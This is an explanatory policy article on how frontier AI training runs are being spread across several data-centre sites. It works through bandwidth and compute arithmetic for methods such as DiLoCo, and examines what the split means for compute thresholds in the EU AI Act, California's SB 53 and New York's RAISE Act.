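# Frontier AI training spread over several sites: effects on compute oversight and verification

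## Why oversight looks for large computing clusters

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". This hardware is a narrow class of specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in large data centres. Governments already restrict exports of these chips. Legislators and researchers have also proposed reporting duties, checks on cloud customers and treaty inspections. Some of these measures are now law, while others are still proposals.

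Nearly all of these measures started from the assumption that developers train "frontier" models, the most capable ones, at one large site that outsiders can identify. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard defence of this approach. Developers can now spread a single training run over several sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware-based controls, describes the assumption of one identifiable site as "increasingly fragile". If that assumption fails, how much oversight is lost depends on what each measure counts, and therefore on what happens in a training run.

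### Training runs, chips and operations

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds good values for those numbers. Chips take a batch of data, compute the network's predictions, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They then repeat the process with the next batch. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in roughly 235,000 such rounds, according to calculations in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

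Developers usually train the model further after this, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts, before putting it into service. Answering users, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that it takes up most of the world's AI compute. The presence of many AI chips in a building therefore doesn't prove that they are being used for training.

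Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point in estimates of AI hardware, has 528 units that do this. Each performs 1,024 operations per tick of a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, for a total of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (see the reference page *peak FLOPS*). Nvidia also gives a figure twice as high, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

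Two units in this field look almost alike and measure different things. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition, and a number of FLOP is a quantity of work. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. The first is like the distance a car has covered and the second like the reading on its speedometer. Written usage is untidy: some researchers put "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed, and the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends the slash for that reason. The two are connected as follows:

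total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 1,600 years to do that much computation, and an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000, according to IFP, a US think tank. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that OpenAI finished in 90 to 100 days. OpenAI could train the model that quickly because it used a very large cluster, which is a set of chips networked to work on one job. The chips were all adjusting the same model, so they had to keep exchanging results, and this tied frontier training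 to one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes the traditional arrangement as a large, tightly coupled system whose identical chips must stay in near-perfect synchronisation.

### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and few companies can make it.

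Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts (MW), excluding networking, storage and cooling. It needs an industrial building, a large power connection and several permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 MW existed in 2023, few enough for a regulator to review. They also note that owners can conceal some facilities, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so finding the building does not show what runs inside it.

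A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect it. Also, while one customer is using a chip, another cannot. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, however, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish two ways to quantify compute. An inspector can measure hardware by counting chips and looking up their speed, and a regulator can measure a training run by asking how many operations went into a particular model. The hardware figure limits how many operations a training run could have used in a given period, so an overseer can use one figure to check the other. Talent has no comparable measure, and the nearest substitutes are things like citation counts.

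At the time of their paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Some of these properties depend more than others on the hardware being in one place. The supply chain is just as concentrated wherever the chips end up. Excludability mostly remains, since a chip in a small hall is as easy to disconnect as one in a large hall, but anyone who wants to stop a run has to reach every site that can continue it. Spreading a run over several sites affects the two senses of quantifiability differently. Each site's hardware can still be counted, but calculating the run's total compute requires adding up the compute used at every site, and the operator of one site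 may not know how much the others used, or even that other sites are involved.

Spreading training over several sites affects detectability most. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this in 2024. They wrote that effective compute governance depends on large amounts of compute requiring a large data centre, because large data centres are rarer, more expensive, easier to spot and more likely to host a big training run. They warned that training methods that need less communication would let developers use several smaller sites, making it harder to identify the ones that matter. They left open how far this trend would go.

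According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the critic Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which Mueller thinks is unrealistic at best. This seems too strong for frontier training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so oversight aimed at them would leave nearly all computing alone. The objection would be stronger if consumer hardware became good enough for frontier training, a possibility that Sastry and colleagues raise.

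### What overseers measure

The main oversight tools start from different observations:

- Under a training-compute threshold, a regulator asks how many operations in total went into a model.
- Under a registration rule, the owner of a cluster reports its size, usually as a peak speed in FLOP/s.
- Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a cloud company establishes who is renting its chips and, in some versions, reports very large jobs.
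- Export controls, and the location checks that would support them, concern which country a chip is in and who holds it.
- Observers without access to a site work from its buildings and its power supply.
- Treaty inspectors would compare the workloads that a state has declared with what its chips actually did.

Total operations describe the training run itself, as do declared workloads if the declaration is honest. The other observations describe hardware, buildings or contracts, and the overseer has to infer the run from them. With a single cluster this is simple, because one owner, one site and one power connection correspond to one run. That may no longer hold when the run is spread over several sites, so an overseer can correctly measure what a rule covers and still miss the model the rule was meant to catch.

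### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussion conflates two ways training can extend beyond a single site. To separate the two, they ask how many places a run's chips are in and how many parties contribute them.

In *distributed training*, one organisation coordinates the training of one model across several distant sites. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example and contrast it with Grok 3, which xAI trained at one site. They trace the motive largely to electricity, because the largest runs of 2025 already needed well over 100 MW and several medium-sized power connections can be easier to get than one large one.

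In *decentralised training*, many independent contributors pool chips over the internet, and no one owns all the hardware. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way, using chips on different continents that communicated at ordinary internet speeds. Decentralisation is still partly an aim, because a run can remain centralised in its software, if all updates pass through one server, or in its organisation, if someone assigns the work and monitors the machines. Kryś and colleagues found no training system that had eliminated both kinds of centralisation.

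Other writers use these terms differently. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses "decentralized" for a company that splits training across its own data centres, and Epoch AI uses the word for both distributed and decentralised runs. The difference matters to regulators because a distributed run has a developer on whom they can impose a reporting duty, a licence condition or a fine, and its sites are few and still large. Epoch AI considers compute easy to track when it is in big data centres connected by dedicated fibre links. A fully decentralised run might have no one on whom regulators could impose these obligations.

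Decentralised training runs are small for now. INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs of late 2025 used roughly a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their scale had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that such projects could gather enough hardware to match the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the big cloud companies to stay ahead, since they can use any technique that helps volunteers, and new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. For oversight of the most capable models, distributed training is therefore a more immediate problem than decentralised training.

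### The five-campus example

To test each rule on the same numbers, suppose that one developer trains one model on five campuses, each with 30,000 H100-equivalents, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. For one campus, the formula gives 30,000 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds, or about 9.2×10^25 FLOP.

| | One campus | All five |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Peak speed | 3×10^19 FLOP/s | 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s |
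| Total operations in 90 days | 9.2×10^25 FLOP | 4.6×10^26 FLOP |
| Power draw | 48 MW | 240 MW |

These assumptions are typical, but other values are plausible. Sastry and colleagues used 30% utilisation in a cost estimate, which would lower the total to about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Ninety days matches GPT-4's training run, but runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI estimates that extending them stops being worthwhile at around nine months. A nine-month run on the same five campuses would use about 1.4×10^27 FLOP, with no change in the hardware that an inspector would see. These figures don't account for any efficiency that the developer loses by splitting the run.

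The 48 MW figure assumes 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and networking and cooling use the rest. The overhead factors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* imply a higher peak of 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, so the developer would probably want a 50 to 60 MW connection for each campus. Newer chips need less power for the same number of operations, so an equally fast campus with 2026 hardware would draw less than 48 MW.

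The example's campuses together hold half as many H100-equivalents as the largest data centre of late 2025, which held about 300,000, and about 1% of the world's stock at the time. These comparisons are approximate because Epoch AI's published counts of H100-equivalents use 8-bit speed, while the example uses 16-bit speed. The two methods agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit precision, but differ for others. Each campus is at the bottom of the range of AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which runs from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW.

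A campus of that size is still large enough for serious work. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the company's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, and many of the models needed "considerably less". One of the five campuses, working alone for 90 days, would come within 10% of 10^26 FLOP.

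## How one training run is spread over several sites

The five campuses in the example can train one model only if they exchange results as they go. The developer can run the ordinary training procedure over very fast dedicated links, which yields the same model that a single cluster would. Google and Meta have described training across several buildings this way. The developer can also change the procedure so that much slower links are enough, at some risk to the model's quality. This method is newer, and public tests of it have used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

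### Data parallelism

Developers divide a run among chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits single multiplications between chips, and pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the network to different groups of chips. Data parallelism leaves the model whole and splits the training data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which appeared in 2025, treats data parallelism as the conceptually simplest way to spread a run over distant sites. In the five-campus example, each training step would go like this:

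1. Every campus holds an identical copy of the model.
2. Each campus takes a fifth of the next batch of data, runs it through its copy and measures the error.
3. From the error it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter rose slightly.
4. The campuses exchange their gradients and average them.
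5. Every campus adjusts its copy by the same average, so the next step begins with five identical copies again.

In its simplest form, the adjustment to each parameter is:

new value = old value − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose one parameter is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.01, and the five campuses calculate gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.3, so every campus subtracts 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 from the parameter and gets 0.497. A single cluster processing the whole batch would get the same result, because the gradient of a batch is the mean of the gradients of its equal parts. Splitting the data therefore doesn't reduce model quality, but it can slow training, because no campus can finish the step until the last gradient arrives.

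Most of the other exchanges in a large run stay inside a building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta arranged runs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta kept tensor parallelism and two other communication-heavy methods within zones of a single building, and used pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates slow links because the chips can send the gradient for one layer while they calculate the next. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

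Data parallelism between sites doesn't suit every model. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, but the sites still have to synchronise all the parameters. Li and colleagues found that as the number of experts grows, it becomes better to split the layers between buildings and use data parallelism only within each building.

### Traffic between the five campuses

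Suppose that the model in the example has one trillion parameters, and that the campuses average their gradients with a ring all-reduce, the method Epoch AI assumes in its own design. The sites form a ring, pass partial sums around it until each site has the complete total for one share of the parameters, and then pass those totals around. With N sites, each site sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the full gradient, which for five sites is 1.6 times. The average traffic is:

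traffic sent per site = 2(N − 1)/N × parameters × bits per value ÷ seconds between synchronisations

One trillion 16-bit values make 16 terabits (Tbit). Multiplying by 1.6 and dividing by a 10-second step gives about 2.6 Tbit/s leaving each campus and the same amount entering it.

The 10-second step is realistic. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the ratio behind Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1. The five campuses together sustain about 5.9×10^19 FLOP/s, so in 10 seconds they can train a trillion-parameter model on roughly 100 million tokens, if the model uses all its parameters on every token. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek v3 used, a step would take about 6.4 seconds and the traffic would rise to 4 Tbit/s.

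These averages assume that the transfer can take up the whole step. If the chips instead had to stop while the gradients travelled, and the developer wanted to lose no more than 5% of the computing time, the exchange would have to finish in half a second, and each campus would need about 51 Tbit/s. A real system would need a bandwidth between the two figures, because much of the transfer, but not all of it, can overlap with calculation.

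Either figure is within reach of a large cloud company. *Multicluster training*, a reference page on the technique, quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the company's dedicated network between its AI data centres carries up to 400 Tbit/s. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 1,000 km link adds 5 milliseconds each way, which is very little in a 10-second step. NVIDIA tested the effect of distance by training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 chips in one data centre and then on about as many divided between two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart. The divided run reached over 96% of the original speed. That test used a fiftieth of the chips in the five-campus example, so it is better evidence about distance than about scale.

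Epoch AI analysed a far larger hypothetical case. It listed 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one, all connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts (GW) in total and could complete a run of 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. With the assumed model size of 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step would take just under 5 seconds, and the sites would have to synchronise within a quarter of a second.

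Signals would travel the length of the network in only 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is the harder constraint, because neighbouring sites would need links of 6,000 Tbit/s, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the computing hardware about $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. In the worst case, where the sites never transfer data and calculate at the same time, splitting the run would lengthen it by five days.

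### Low-communication training

A developer without dedicated fibre can have the sites synchronise less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed the method that most later work builds on. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, uses two loops.

In the inner loop, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps (the inner steps), without communicating with the other sites. The copies diverge as they train. In the outer step that follows, each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the last synchronisation. The sites average these movements, and each site applies the result to the parameters they last had in common.

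After 100 inner steps, the parameter that stood at 0.500 might be at 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47 in the five copies, an average drop of 0.05. The simplest rule would set it to 0.45 in every copy. Douillard and colleagues instead treated the average change as if it were a gradient and fed it to an optimiser with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produced much better models than plain averaging. On a standard web-text dataset, eight workers matched fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

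The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because all the data still moves at once and the sites stop training until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removed most of this peak. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times, so only a small part of the model is in transit at once. Sites also keep training while a fragment travels, and merge the result a few steps late. Epoch AI reports that this version, with the transmitted values cut to 4 bits, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

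For the trillion-parameter model on five campuses, the average traffic sent per campus would be:

| Synchronisation | 16-bit values | 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (10 seconds) | 2.6 Tbit/s | 640 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps (1,000 seconds) | 26 Gbit/s | 6.4 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps (5,000 seconds) | 5.1 Gbit/s | 1.3 Gbit/s |

Four-bit values exchanged every 100 steps need 400 times less capacity than 16-bit gradients exchanged at every step. The resulting 6.4 Gbit/s would fit on a typical business internet connection, which Epoch AI puts at 10 Gbit/s. This result depends on the streaming method. With the original method, the campuses would train for 1,000 seconds and then stand idle for another 1,000 while the data moved over the same 6.4 Gbit/s connection, doubling the length of the run. The difference in required capacity between the two ends of the table is also the main difficulty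 for proposals to cap the data links between groups of chips.

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the sites in lockstep, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a method that avoids this delay. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects one fragment at a time from whichever learners are ready, averages the movements and sends the updated fragment back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update. If a learner fails, the others carry on, and when it returns it copies the current model from one of them.

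Douillard reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism.

The team also showed that the sites don't all have to take part throughout. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, it added temporary learners during training, up to three times the permanent number, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time with no clear loss of quality. It also combined two generations of Google's own chips in one run, so the sites need not have the same hardware.

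### The cost in model quality

Low-communication training is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because each site spends most of its time adjusting parameters that no longer match those at the other sites. Published estimates of the resulting penalty differ. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studies how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. From its results, Epoch AI calculates that a developer using eight nodes instead of one needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same performance. Extending that trend to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of six. For five sites it would give about 1.4, so the example's run of 4.6×10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as an ordinary run of 3.3×10^26 FLOP. That is a substantial penalty, but the model would still be well beyond what any one of the campuses could train alone in the same time.

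Google's results with Decoupled DiLoCo are more favourable. Models from Google's Gemma 4 family averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks after Decoupled DiLoCo training and 64.4% after conventional training. For a 5-billion-parameter model, the method scored slightly lower on text (69.8% against 70.1%) and slightly higher on images (58.8% against 58.7%), but these differences are too small to mean much. Google compared the two methods at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, with eight learners, and found similar performance each time. Google also says the method does better relative to conventional training as models grow.

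If that trend continues, the penalty for a frontier model could be close to zero. But a trillion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than the largest in that comparison, and benchmark averages can hide differences that matter to a developer. Poorly chosen settings can also hurt performance. In a test with learners running at different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7% when the team let the syncer proceed as soon as a single learner reported. Adding a short grace period for the slower learners reversed nearly all of the drop.

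Meta has so far avoided the trade-off. To reduce traffic between buildings, its engineers considered only methods that leave the calculation unchanged, because the alternatives would complicate the work of the people who tune and debug the model. A company that has spent billions on a cluster has little reason to risk the quality of its main model to save money on fibre.

A developer may have a reason to accept some risk in exchange for reliability. The Google team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, and measured goodput, the share of cluster time that goes into useful training. With 150,000 chips, a conventional run that could reconfigure itself around failures reached 88%, and a run with eight decoupled learners reached 98%. With 1.2 million chips, the conventional run reached 58% and the decoupled run 88%. A developer would probably see smaller gains today, because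 chips fail less often than the simulation assumed. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours in Meta's recent training runs, about a fifth of the simulated rate. As clusters grow towards a million chips, though, developers could come to choose decoupled training more for its tolerance of failures than for its bandwidth savings. That tolerance would also make a run harder to halt by closing one site.

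### Frontier runs across several buildings

Google has confirmed the widest spread of any AI developer. *multicluster training* quotes a Google executive saying that the company trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 Google chips held one copy of the model, and Google used ordinary synchronous data parallelism between the groups. According to Epoch AI, Google split the Gemini 2.5 run among several data centre buildings near one another.

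OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. It has disclosed less about how far apart the clusters were, but an OpenAI paper describes large synchronous jobs that fill most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests that the sites were in one region rather than on opposite sides of the country.

Li and colleagues state that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and the next generation, Llama 4, on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta trained its current Muse models on Prometheus, a supercluster in New Albany, Ohio. According to Lee and colleagues, Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings connected by miles of fibre. They also report that some of the buildings are temporary-style structures that were put up quickly, and that Meta intends to expand the cluster to about a million chips.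 Meta used the first phase of Prometheus for both pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and reinforcement learning.

Whether the Muse models count as a multi-site run depends on how "site" is defined. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes buildings in "a single larger region", while Lee and colleagues place the supercluster at the New Albany data centre. An inspector would find several clusters if each building counted separately, but only one if all the chips working on the same model counted together. The inspector would have little trouble identifying that single cluster, because the buildings are close together and belong to one company.

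### Capacity for runs between distant sites

Several companies have built or sold connections that would let a training run span greater distances. Announcements often don't make clear whether a run has been completed over such a connection.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes the largest system of this kind. A dedicated optical network links the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in one year for this network. It says it linked the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. It did not name a model that had trained on both Fairwater sites together. The network also has other uses, such as moving different customers' jobs to wherever chips are free.

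OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists the Fairwater supercomputers and a site in Abilene, Texas, among those OpenAI uses to train frontier models. It describes pretraining as many chips working in lockstep and explains how a new network protocol keeps them synchronized when links fail, but it covers only the network within a supercomputer. It gives no indication that one pretraining run spanned Texas and Wisconsin. OpenAI may have used the sites for different models or different stages of work.

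Meta is preparing to train over longer distances but had not reported a run between regions by May 2026. Li and colleagues expect power shortages to force the company to spread future runs over regions that may be more than 200 km apart. They built a test system with real chips and spools of fibre up to 500 km long to reproduce the delay of a distant site inside one facility.

Smaller customers can now buy something similar. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre sells a service that joins two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to the customer as one cluster.

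Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring large single campuses as long as they can get the power. A distributed run has more links that can fail and needs more complicated software. The developer also has to get permits from several authorities and find skilled workers in several places. A single campus can run any training method, including future ones that need heavy communication, while distant sites can run only the methods their links support. Epoch AI therefore predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt. Once a run needs more than 10 GW, it predicts distributed clusters, with sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

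Electricity is the main reason to spread a run over several sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. A single campus with all the chips in the five-campus example would draw 240 megawatts and fall into this slow category, while each of the five campuses would draw only 48 megawatts. A developer could therefore choose the five-campus layout for commercial reasons unrelated to regulation. However, frontier developers have so far tended to use a few very large sites, and a run on five sites this small would be unusual.

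### Training over the internet

The communication problem is most severe for decentralised projects. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek v3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years over home connections, which upload at about 60 megabits per second. These projects exist only because of low-communication methods. For INTELLECT-1, contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising 8-bit values. The loss of quality seems to have been modest, since the model scored about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

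Covenant AI has since applied this approach to a larger model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, seven times as many as INTELLECT-1. Its training method combines DiLoCo with lower-precision values and sends only the most significant part of each update. The run was in progress when Epoch AI published its survey in December 2025. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, covered a distributed run of that size the following March.

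The increase in model size narrows the roughly thousandfold compute gap with the frontier less than the size alone might suggest. The network behind Covenant-72B, the largest of its kind that Epoch AI found, sustained about 9×10^17 FLOP/s. A leading data centre of the time could sustain about 300 times as much, and the five campuses in the example about 65 times as much.

Epoch AI doubts that these projects will catch up, mainly because of the supply of chips. Bandwidth isn't the reason, since developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save it. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2×10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of what one campus in the example does in 90 days. The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison. Its hardware is worth about $30 billion, and an equal investment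 in AI chips would support a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. However, Bitcoin miners are paid directly for their computing, and no decentralised training project has yet offered an incentive on that scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of its computing goes into producing the model's attempts at tasks. A site that only produces attempts needs tasks and a current copy of the model. It exchanges no gradients with other sites and sends text and scores to wherever the developer updates the model.

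One hundred million tokens of that text, at 32 bits each, come to 3.2 gigabits, while one set of 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model is 5,000 times larger. Each site still has to receive updated copies of the model, and sending a 16-bit copy every 1,000 seconds would need 16 Gbit/s into each site. These copies can arrive late, because in asynchronous reinforcement learning sites keep producing attempts with a version that is often two to five updates old while the new one is on its way. The traffic is therefore far below that of ordinary pretraining, though in this example it is no lower than that of pretraining with Streaming DiLoCo.

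Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. The company improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 nodes, and the machines that produced the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Although this kind of training is easy to distribute, the company ran INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware.

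The technique matters more to frontier developers as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of total compute. Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a future 10 GW cluster would go to reinforcement learning and generating training data rather than to pretraining. A developer could then update the model on one campus, where the chips are tightly connected, and generate the attempts wherever it had spare chips, including those otherwise used to serve users. If the split were similar to INTELLECT-2's, an overseer who measured only the campus that updates the model would count a fifth of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

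## Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. The European Union, California and New York have all passed such laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. The EU, California and New York laws all set their limit for the whole model, not for each building. Splitting a run over five campuses therefore doesn't change the total that is compared with the threshold, but it does change how easily anyone other than the developer can confirm that total.

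### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (roughly, one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes such capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these provisions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the act.

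The provider counts its own training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Providers have to plan large runs and allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run begins. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life. The notice states the total to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the total, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to give notice, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

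These duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union". The threshold also has no condition about where the chips are. Five campuses in the United States would count in the same way as one campus in France, provided that the developer offered the model in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which gives the Commission a contact even if every chip is abroad.

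### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the same threshold in 2023. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The developer in the five-campus example plans a run of 4.6×10^26 FLOP, so the law would apply to it from the first day of training.

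California requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The transparency report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require developers to disclose the compute total, which determines whether the law applies to them.

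SB 53's definition of a frontier model contains no condition about sites, the ownership of the chips or the links between them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, copies that definition almost word for word. However, its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

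The training location can therefore affect whether the New York act applies. Splitting a run makes the act more likely to apply, because one campus in the state would probably be enough to show that the developer had partly developed the model there. The act would also apply if the developer offered the model to customers in New York, wherever it had trained the model.

The RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If five companies each contributed a campus to train one model, New York could treat them as a single developer and add up their compute. In California, a court might first have to decide which of them had trained the model.

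Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office that receives it can ask for more, so it could presumably request compute totals and a list of training sites without a new law.

### Which computation counts

California and New York count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU definition is broader. It covers all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

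The broader definition matters for work that a developer can easily move to another site. An overseer might not realise that a campus generating only training text is part of the run. The European Commission counts the computation behind any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The same principle seems to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

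SB 53 and the RAISE Act name reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so it is more open to dispute whether compute used to generate that data counts. Suppose four of the five campuses train the model while the fifth spends the same 90 days generating data for it, at the same utilisation. The EU total is still 4.6×10^26 FLOP, but a narrow reading of the state laws would exclude the fifth campus and give 3.7×10^26. Both figures are well above the 10^26 threshold, but for a smaller run the reading could decide whether the state laws apply.

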